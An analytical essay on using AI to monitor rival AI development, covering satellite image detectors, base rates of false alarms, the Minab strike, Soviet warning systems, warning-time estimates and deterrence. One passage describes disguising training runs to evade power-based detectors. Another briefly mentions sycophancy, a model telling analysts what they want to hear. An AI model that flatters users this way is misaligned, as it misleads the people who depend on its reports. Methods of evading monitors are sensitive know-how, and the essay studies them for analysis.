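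AI companies also have commercial reasons to reveal information that a weapons laboratory would hide. They announce data centers to impress investors, publish papers to attract researchers and release models to win customers. Several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so rivals can test them directly, which they can't do with a nuclear power's latest warheads.

Permits, utility announcements and company reports make sites easier to study in the United States than in China, where analysts rely more on images and on what companies and local governments choose to announce. AI Frontiers argues that espionage is also easier for China, because Western laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. But American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so Chinese analysts can test them only through the public service.

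## What AI adds to monitoring, and how far its alarms can be believed

Governments and companies increasingly use AI to sort through satellite images, customs records and company filings. The working systems closest to tracking AI development monitor warships, aircraft and ordinary building sites. A covert AI project would be harder to find, partly because such projects are rare. When almost none of the sites being checked hides one, most alarms will be false even if the detector is accurate.

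### The work AI takes over

The most developed use of AI in monitoring is finding objects in satellite images. The software outlines each aircraft or crane it detects and gives a confidence score. Related software compares two pictures of the same place and marks what has changed, ideally ignoring differences in season and sunlight. Researchers judge such systems by recall, the share of real objects they find, and precision, the share of their reports that are correct. An operator can usually raise recall by accepting reports with lower confidence, but precision then falls.

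Published accuracy figures for military systems are few and old. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites 2024 Pentagon data on Maven, an American intelligence and targeting platform built by Palantir. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. AI has advanced so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

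Language models can translate foreign documents, search them and extract facts. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes a model that extracted the location, capacity and operating status of data centers from company filings, sustainability reports and a trade database. The researchers combined the results with satellite images and energy statistics. Combining records matters because a land purchase, a power contract and an order for cooling units may each look ordinary until software links them to the same owner.

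Software can also flag unusual patterns in a facility's power use. During a training run, chips repeat the same step over and over, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a statistical method that picks out this rhythm from a facility's total power use, even as it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent when the operator did not try to hide them. The method needs a meter that reads the site's power at least twice a second. Few states would let a rival install one, so for now the method is a proposal.

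Intelligence agencies already use AI to choose what analysts read and to help them write. A 2025 New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, describes models that scan intercepted messages and queue the most interesting ones for human analysts. The CIA has also developed a tool that creates virtual versions of foreign leaders to help analysts assess those leaders' positions. The evidence about China is weaker. The security company Recorded Future found military purchases of AI models and servers, but often could not tell how the buyers used them. It also found a patent application for a military model that would draft operational plans, though such a system may be far from working.

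### Tracking American forces in the Iran war

The clearest public case of commercial AI monitoring comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. MizarVision, a Shanghai company, posted satellite pictures of American ships and aircraft on social media. One set showed 11 F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base, according to headlines collected by Pekingnology. The company uses software to label what the images contain. This lets users identify bases and equipment in minutes instead of hours, according to Army Recognition, which cites American defense intelligence reported by ABC News.

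MizarVision and similar firms combine the pictures with public flight and shipping data, much of it from signals that aircraft and ships broadcast to avoid collisions. These signals can identify an aircraft that is only a shape in a photograph. If an aircraft stops transmitting, it can still show up in the pictures.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company claims on its website to have used this method to track the American build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance", and to follow American medium-range missiles around Asia in real time. The company does not disclose its clients or the sources of its data. Outsiders can check whether it correctly identified the aircraft in the pictures it chooses to post, but they can't count the aircraft it missed.

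FlightGlobal reports that Iran later attacked a number of the sites and assets that MizarVision had shown. This does not prove that Iran used the pictures, because the large American bases were well known and Iran had other suppliers. Kasapoglu recounts that Washington sanctioned MizarVision in May 2026 for publishing images of American operations. It also sanctioned two other Chinese firms, Earth Eye and Chang Guang Satellite Technology, for supplying images to Iran. According to NDTV's summary of a Washington Post report, American officials and analysts disagree about how serious the threat is, and some question whether adversaries are actively using the AI tools.

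### CGEarthEye, an image model with published results

Chang Guang has revealed much more about its technology. The company operates the Jilin-1 satellites, which it says can photograph all of China every 15 days. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the company built to interpret the pictures. The developers first trained the models on 15 million unlabelled images, adjusting them to give matching descriptions of different crops of one picture, or of pictures of one place in different seasons. They then trained versions for particular tasks on much smaller sets of labelled images. The work took 150 days on 16 Nvidia chips, a tiny fraction of the computing used in a frontier training run.

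The company tested a smaller version on Longhua, a district of Shenzhen, using images with 75-centimeter pixels. The system found 83 percent of 253 construction cranes, and 95 percent of the cranes it reported were real. It did worse at detecting buildings that had gone up or come down between the first and third quarters of 2023. It found 65 percent of the 979 changes, and 86 percent of the changes it reported were real.

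The labelled examples of building changes came from five other parts of China, so the Shenzhen result gives some idea of how the system performs in an unfamiliar place. Its combined score for recall and precision there was 0.74, while the largest version scored between 0.83 and 0.98 on three standard collections of test images. Part of the difference may come from the size of the model or the difficulty of the district, but a buyer who relied on the standard tests would have overestimated how well the system would perform in Shenzhen.

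The system's main advantage is speed. Its smaller version processes about 23,000 square kilometers an hour on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, one card could scan all of Inner Mongolia, about 1.2 million square kilometers, in just over two days.

There is no public evidence that Iran used CGEarthEye. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought a satellite from Chang Guang in 2024 and reportedly used it to gather intelligence for strikes on American bases in March 2026. But CGEarthEye, the image model, is a separate product that does not come with the satellite.

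### What carries over to data centers

A data center under construction needs cranes and soon becomes a large new building, so both Shenzhen tests are relevant to its early stages. Commercial firms already monitor AI sites this way. SynMax, a company that applies AI to satellite images, has produced estimates suggesting that many American projects will miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, though the builders deny this.

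SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* compares the company's forecasts with reported opening dates at 168 projects. SynMax was testing its own product, and reported dates can be wrong, as Khazna's announcements about its site in Ajman were. More importantly, the test covers only known sites, so it can't show whether the software would find an unknown one.

Finding unknown data centers is much harder than finding fighter jets. An F-22 looks the same in Israel as in Virginia, while data centers vary with the company, the climate and the country. FAS calls automated detection of data centers in images "primarily conceptual", because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Data centers also don't broadcast a signal that analysts could check the images against. Fast detection is less valuable too, because data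 centers, unlike warships, don't move.

Public records offer another way to search. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) used machine learning to identify AI sites from descriptions of data centers, including their power capacity, cooling and equipment density. Few sites are publicly confirmed to do AI work, and an unconfirmed site may still do it, so the researchers chose a method that learns from the confirmed cases without assuming that the rest do no AI work. They treat the result as a screen and give borderline sites only partial weight. The method suits energy planning, where most owners have no reason to hide, but a covert project would publish few of the details the method needs.

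Even a perfect detector of AI data centers would leave the main question open, because one building can train models or serve customers.

### How the tools go wrong

No covert frontier AI site has been publicly confirmed. Developers would have to train a detector on sites that companies built openly and hope that secret ones look similar.

A detector may give no sign that its input is unlike its training data. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force major general, who blamed the training data. The system is old, but the problem persists wherever detectors are used in conditions that differ from their training examples. An analyst should not trust a detector's confidence scores for Chinese sites until someone has tested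 it on those sites.

Rivals can also try to deceive a detector. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because of camouflage. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways in which an operator might disguise a training run's power use. Only one defeated their detector, and in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Longer observation made this disguise much less effective. Over a full day, the detector caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

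Language models can also invent facts. A model writes what is likely to follow from the text it has read, so when a filing leaves out a site's capacity, the model's summary may include a plausible but invented number. If other reports repeat the number, an analyst may mistake them for independent confirmation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also mentions sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An analyst who asks for evidence of a secret project may get a stronger case than the documents support.

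A model trained on an agency's own reports picks up the agency's biases. Zoe Haver, who wrote the Recorded Future study, expects a model trained on Chinese intelligence reports to reproduce the Communist Party ideology that often pervades them. American reports have biases too. If past assessments exaggerated China's progress, a model trained on them may well do the same.

### The Minab strike

People can catch many of these errors by checking the software's work, but they may stop checking because they expect the software to do it. This may have happened before an American strike on an Iranian school, though that is disputed. On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school had once been part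 of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated the two since at least 2016, but the American targeting database still listed the site as military.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. By their account, the compound was a fixed target that had probably been on a list since before the war, while the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made the mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

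Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, however, told Bloomberg in September that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also pointed to cuts in the staff who work to protect civilians, and to the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

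EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

These accounts all trace the error to an outdated record, and none shows that AI decided on its own to attack. They differ over whether anyone should have expected the software to notice it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. If so, the software could not have checked the target against the analyst's note. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to look for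 information that would disqualify a target, which suggests that Maven did not do this reliably before.

Outdated records could distort the monitoring of AI projects in the same way. A database might list a building as an empty shell long after its owner has filled it with chips, or as a training site after it has been turned over to customers. If analysts assume that no warning means the software has checked the entry, nobody will correct it.

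### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system examines 500 large sites, and that two of them house covert AI projects. The system flags 95 percent of covert projects. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. On average, the results are:

Covert projects flagged: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

Innocent sites flagged: 498 × 0.05 = 24.9

Share of flags that are right: 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 24.9) ≈ 7 percent

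The system flags about 27 sites, and about 25 of them are innocent, so a flagged site has about a 2 in 27 chance of being covert. The system's 95 percent detection rate is the share of covert projects that it flags, but a leader may mistake it for the chance that a flagged site is covert.

The system is still useful. A flagged site is about 18 times more likely to be covert than one chosen at random, which has a 0.4 percent chance. Analysts who could not study 500 sites closely might be able to study the 27 that were flagged.

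A second sensor can help a great deal, but only if its errors differ from the first sensor's. The table covers the case where the second sensor is as accurate as the first and analysts act only when both flag a site.

| Second sensor | Covert projects among the flags | Innocent sites among the flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 24.9 | 7% |
| Always gives the same result as the first | 1.9 | 24.9 | 7% |
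| Copies the first half the time, otherwise independent | 1.9 | 13.1 | 12% |
| Fully independent | 1.8 | 1.2 | 59% |

Even partial copying removes most of the benefit. This is a particular risk with AI, because two image models trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes, and two language models may rely on the same misleading press release. Waiting for agreement also raises the chance of missing at least one of the two covert projects, from about 10 percent with one sensor to about 19 percent when two independent sensors must agree.

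Reducing false alarms does more good than finding a larger share of covert projects. With perfect detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct stays at about 7 percent. With 95 percent detection and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it rises to 28 percent.

Five hundred is a plausible number of large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is about what 10,000 H100s need. Many other sites draw similar amounts of power, including smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified in the country. If the search covered 2,000 sites and still only two were covert projects, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged sites would be covert projects.

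The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system scans and whether its mistakes repeat. If it examined the 500 sites every month and made new mistakes each time, it would raise about 300 false alarms a year. If the mistakes came from permanent features, such as an unusual roof, it would flag the same 25 sites every month, and analysts could rule them out once.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many projects are covert, and it is zero if none are. Nobody outside the projects knows that number, so nobody can calculate the share.

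### The KGB's computer model

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began using a computer model to warn of an American surprise attack. Its name, VRYAN or RYaN, came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government declassified in 2015, describes the model in detail.

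The model held 40,000 weighted data points on military, political and economic strength. It reportedly used the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. A KGB unit of about 200 people entered new data, and the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received results once a month. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

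The board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of its score falling below 40, but the board found no evidence of contingency plans tied to the score. The board suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

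Moscow also ordered KGB officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later recalled that Moscow had asked for alarming reports, so his colleagues sent them even though they did not believe them. American agencies may have accidentally added to the alarm. The FBI told the board that some double agents had passed on material that could be read as a sign that the United States was planning a pre-emptive attack.

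Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. CIA analysts wrote in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and did not expect a conflict soon. The board concluded in 1990 that the fear was genuine and that American analysts had explained away evidence for it. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that published the CIA analysis, thinks the warnings reflected real fear and also served as propaganda.

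RYaN shows how a warning system can measure the wrong thing, although it was a conventional program and its history is no evidence about the accuracy of modern AI. Its model estimated relative power, and the KGB treated a decline in Soviet power as a sign that an attack was becoming more likely. The score could have been right about power and still revealed nothing about American intentions. More data would not have solved this, because there had never been a surprise nuclear attack to learn from. Officials could make the same mistake with an index of AI progress if it correctly showed that a rival's computing capacity had passed some threshold and they took that as evidence of a plan to dominate.

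To remedy its own side's mistakes, the board suggested that analysts set out each major explanation of the evidence and rate both how likely it is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This approach would also suit AI-drafted assessments. In the example above, a summary that gave only the most likely explanation of a flagged site would call the site innocent and be right 93 percent of the time, but leaders would also need to know about the 7 percent chance that it is not innocent.

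### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union completed its satellite coverage of American missile fields in 1983. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, this increased Soviet warning of an attack by land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. Soviet leaders would have had perhaps ten of those minutes to decide on a response.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the new Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was false. Petrov later said in interviews that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar had shown nothing and that he distrusted the new system. He admitted he had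 not been certain. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had mistaken for rocket exhaust.

One success can't show how reliably humans check automated alarms, though people often cite this episode as proof that they should. At Minab, human reviewers did not catch the error. Petrov knew roughly what an American attack would look like and could check the satellites against radar. An analyst with an AI-generated alarm about a data center generally has neither advantage, but can usually wait for another photograph, whereas Petrov had only minutes to decide.

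## Whether AI-enabled monitoring shortens warning time

An analyst can wait for another photograph only while there is still time to respond. Faster detection on its own leaves more of that time, but one worry is that AI-enabled monitoring could leave less. Warning time could shrink if AI speeds up the monitored project, or if rivals hide their work or hurry because they know they are being watched. Leaders could also waste the time they have by rushing to respond to an alarm.

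### Warning time and decision time

A simple formula gives the warning time, W:

W = D − s − a

D is the time from the first observable sign of a development to the point where a response is too late. s is the delay before the watcher detects the sign, and a is the time analysts need to interpret it. Using AI for monitoring can reduce s and a. The rival's own AI models can also reduce D, because they may help its researchers work faster.

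The table gives three illustrative cases, in months. Slow monitoring relies on people alone, and fast monitoring adds AI.

| Case | D | s + a, slow | W, slow | s + a, fast | W, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data center | 24 | 8 | 16 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Better algorithm on existing chips | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| The same advance, made faster | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The 24 months in the first row roughly match the timetable at Huawei's Horinger site, where the first building was running 20 months after land clearing began, and a large training run would add three or four months. In the second row, the developer finds a better way to use chips it already owns, so outsiders see no sign until about the length of one training run before the result. The delays are guesses. A delay of eight months would allow six months for someone to notice the site and two months to establish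 what it is.

As long as D stays the same, each day saved on detection or analysis adds a day of warning. Even in the last row, where both watchers are too late, the fast one is late by about a week instead of two months. Adopting AI reduces a watcher's warning only if D falls by more than the delays do, which means below 17.5 months in the first case and below 1.25 months in the second.

Leaders' decision time is W minus the time a response takes. If a response takes one month, fast monitoring leaves them about three weeks to decide in the second case. If it takes two months, they have no time to decide, even though the warning came before the deadline.

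Preparing a response in advance helps as much as detecting a rival's AI development earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that military cyber units prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. A negotiation is much harder for one state to prepare alone. When warning time is short, leaders may choose from the responses already prepared, which could well be attacks.

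The 22.5 months of warning in the first case are also less useful than they look, because the warning is only of a building. If leaders would act only on evidence that the site was training a dangerous model, that evidence might not exist until the run had begun, and the watcher would then be in the second case.

### How fast developers build data centers

Published build times support a D of one to several years for new sites. In 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. That range rested partly on forecasts. Epoch AI expected the sites closest to a gigawatt to reach it during 2026, and the 12-month figure for Colossus 2 was its builder's projection. Epoch AI's later summary, *AI data centers*, says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

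If a rival built a site in 12 months and trained on it for three months, D would be 15 months. Fast monitoring would then give 13.5 months of warning, and slow monitoring would give seven. A government that adopted AI monitoring while construction sped up this much would see its warning time fall from 16 months to 13.5. It might blame the new system, but without that system its warning time would have fallen to seven months.

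Large sites also open in stages, so a developer can use the first halls while builders work on the rest. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026, 18 months before the whole site. An observer who measured warning time up to the final opening date would greatly overestimate it.

Rapid growth also makes the earliest signs harder to interpret. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would grow about elevenfold during a two-year build. A site designed to match today's record would open with less than a tenth of the new record capacity, so a warning issued at groundbreaking because of its size might mean little by then.

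### Advances on existing chips

A developer can make large advances without building anything new. Some of the best evidence comes from a test of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI measured how well each model predicted a sample of the company's own computer code that the model hadn't seen, after the first stage of training (pretraining) and before reinforcement learning. This measure is called log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower score is better.

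Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The change matters for warning because some abilities have appeared suddenly as loss fell. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though it does not know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the earlier rate, but five or six months at the rate since February. The estimate in months is rough because it extrapolates a line fitted to less than a year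 of releases.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research paid off at once, on computing power that had been accumulating in the meantime. OpenAI largely agrees. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

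If gw is right, the fast rate may not last. But a rival watching OpenAI in 2026 had to deal with the burst whatever caused it. A state that finds a backlog of good ideas could surprise its rivals in the same way, even without automated research.

Loss also fails to capture gains made after pretraining, when reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's ability while barely changing its loss. Kaplan (2026) made this objection to using loss as a limit on development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also published the loss curve of Anthropic's models. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports some of the figures behind the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many tests. o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902.

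Measuring the total compute used in a training run would not have reliably caught these advances either. ITHome reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took far less. The models under 10^26 FLOP would have fallen below the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked.

Satellites also can't detect improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed computing budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, far less than frontier models use, so the ratios may not hold at that scale.

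### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence that AI shortens D comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal test results, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team estimated that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

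That estimate is less firm than its interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

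If D in the second case shrank in proportion, from three months to about 1.6, fast monitoring would give about ten days of warning, still slightly better than the zero that slow monitoring gave before. A speed-up of more than 2.4 times would wipe out the gain. METR's central estimate is below that figure, but its interval extends above it. D may well shrink less than proportionally, since faster progress on tests doesn't necessarily shorten training runs or construction.

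The same investigation shows why some delays are hard for AI to reduce. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR's report described them publicly on November 5. An outsider who relied on public information therefore learned of them roughly one to four months after training ended. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only when such internal models are counted. Software can read leaked or intercepted documents faster than people can, but that doesn't help when the information never leaves the company.

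Other evidence on acceleration is mixed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four public measures and attributed it to models that reason before answering. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts had implied. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80 percent reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

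Naam's argument uses little or no Anthropic data, and it doesn't contradict METR's finding, because a model that can't finish a month-long project alone may still save a researcher hours every day. The argument is stronger as an objection to forecasts that AI will soon do research without people.

### How fast fully automated research would go

Estimates of how long fully automated AI research would take to produce a decisive lead range from days to years. Hendrycks and Khoja report that the researcher David Abecassis thinks such a lead could emerge within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. They reply that in most projections, reaching superintelligence takes months to years.

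Even with fast monitoring, which has a delay of 1.25 months, a two-week process would be over before analysts understood the first sign. If the process took six months, fast monitoring would give almost five months of warning and slow monitoring would give three. If it took two years, the choice between them would matter much less.

The argument for a very fast process is that improvements compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of advances like the one its models produced in mathematics is conceivable in pretraining as soon as 2027.

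Mathematics may be a misleading guide to the pace of AI research, because proofs don't require experiments. OpenAI says that AI research relies more on experiments, and these need chips, which faster thinking can't supply. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. A lead within days would therefore have to come from changes that need no new large run, such as better software around an existing model or short bursts of reinforcement learning. Developers have made large gains this way before, so a lead within days is possible, but months seem more likely on present evidence. No one has observed fully automated AI research, so the evidence can't settle the question.

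A fast advance in AI might also not produce a decisive lead. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country would gain one, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state with automated research could expand its effort enough to gain a decisive lead even if the two countries started only months apart. Even then, the state would need time to turn better designs into working weapons.

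Part of the dispute is about which event to start counting from. If the first sign is thousands of AI systems already designing their successors, D may be very short. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from a research institute that favors halting advanced AI development, describes this as the latest point at which a state could react. It adds that automation advances in small steps, so there may never be a clear moment when a rival crosses the threshold. The essay argues for monitoring chip manufacture and the gathering of chips in data centers instead. Those signs give far more notice, but most of the projects they reveal will be harmless.

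### Rivals who hide or hurry

Monitoring might shorten warning time by leading a rival to hide its work, which increases s, or to hurry, which reduces D. Chinese developers already hide some activities. They buy access to American models through resellers, and an American official said that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of banned Nvidia chips. But bans and export controls gave them reason to hide these activities whether or not anyone used AI to look for them. These cases show that developers can hide activities, but give little idea of how much more they would hide if monitoring improved.

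Hiding a training run can also slow the rival down. The one disguise that defeated Kimpson and colleagues' power detector also made training less efficient. Judging by their small-scale tests, a three-month run would take about six to 11 months with it on the same chips. If the watcher eventually saw through the disguise, it could have more warning than if the rival had not hidden the run. A rival with spare chips could avoid much of this delay.

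There is less evidence that rivals would hurry. A developer that expects sabotage or new export controls has a motive to finish first. But commercial developers are already racing one another, so fear of foreign observers may not speed them up much. Hendrycks and Khoja think poor visibility is the greater danger because it would push states toward early or mistaken escalation. Neither side has a clear historical case from AI to support it.

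### The "Two Moonshots" exercise

A RAND exercise offers some evidence about how officials might behave when they learn of a rival's project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". A companion RAND report explains that the scenario belongs to a series in which players act as the senior officials who meet to advise the American president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Girven, writing in RAND's newsletter, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

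The scenario has two turns. In the first, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the players did not all define it the same way. In the second turn, a leading American company says that one of its systems has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

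Players first had to judge whether such technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

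The players also showed how a warning can lead the monitoring country to speed up its own AI development. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules to remove obstacles to American AI. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter Chinese progress, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. If the real US government sped up American work, China would have less time to respond to American advances.

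These results don't show that a shorter deadline causes aggressive advice, because RAND did not assign groups different deadlines and compare them. Players who already distrusted China may have been readier to believe that time was short. The sample was also small, with six runs of one scenario, all from the American side. The results are still useful because they show that players who received the same reports disagreed about how much time they had. Better monitoring could resolve disagreement about when a Chinese data center will open, but it would do less to settle what AGI would let its owner do.

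### Alarms that arrive at machine speed

Another fear is that leaders will feel they must respond quickly because an alarm came quickly. "Two Moonshots" did not test this, since its players received ordinary intelligence reports. The Minab strike does not settle the question either, because officials blamed the shortage of time there on the order for an overwhelming first assault.

An earlier alarm gives leaders more time to check it, because the deadline for acting stays the same. The Soviet satellites that caused the false alarm of 1983 had also more than doubled Moscow's warning time for a real missile attack, which left longer to check an alarm against radar. Leaders could usually take weeks to check an alarm about a data center. They would still have to resist advisers who argued that waiting was too dangerous, and that argument is harder to answer when nobody knows D.

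False alarms could waste more time than the software's speed saves. In the earlier example of 500 sites, the software flagged 27, nearly all of them innocent. If a single team spent a week on each, in random order, it would take 14 weeks on average to finish examining a covert project among them. That would still leave well over a year of warning for a new data center, but it would be too late for the three-month advance on existing chips.

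## Whether mutual monitoring deters rivals or provokes attack

A government that learns of a threatening AI project in time can negotiate, speed up its own work or attack. Some strategists think the threat of attack will keep rivals from starting such projects. Critics fear that relying on this threat will lead governments to attack harmless projects. The dispute is mainly about monitoring AI projects, but the use of AI for monitoring also matters because it would produce many of the warnings that leaders act on.

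### The argument for deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which rests on four premises: a decisive lead in AI is possible, rivals can detect a bid for one before it succeeds, they can disable the project, and each state refrains from making such a bid because it knows this.

A state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could speed up all its later military innovation. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals could not rely on its promises. An American assurance of peaceful use, for example, would do little to comfort Russia. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the lead would be worth so much. He argues that a nuclear power can answer coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, so even a state far ahead in AI would have limited leverage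 over the United States or China. Leaders who agree with Fearon would have much less reason to attack.

Frontier projects look vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nothing can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data center would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

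A state that expects rivals to disable its project has less reason to start it. The paper claims that this restraint needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation. It does not recommend letting the standoff last for decades. It expresses the hope that the standoff will give states a reason to accept inspections, and that verification will then allow AI development to continue more safely.

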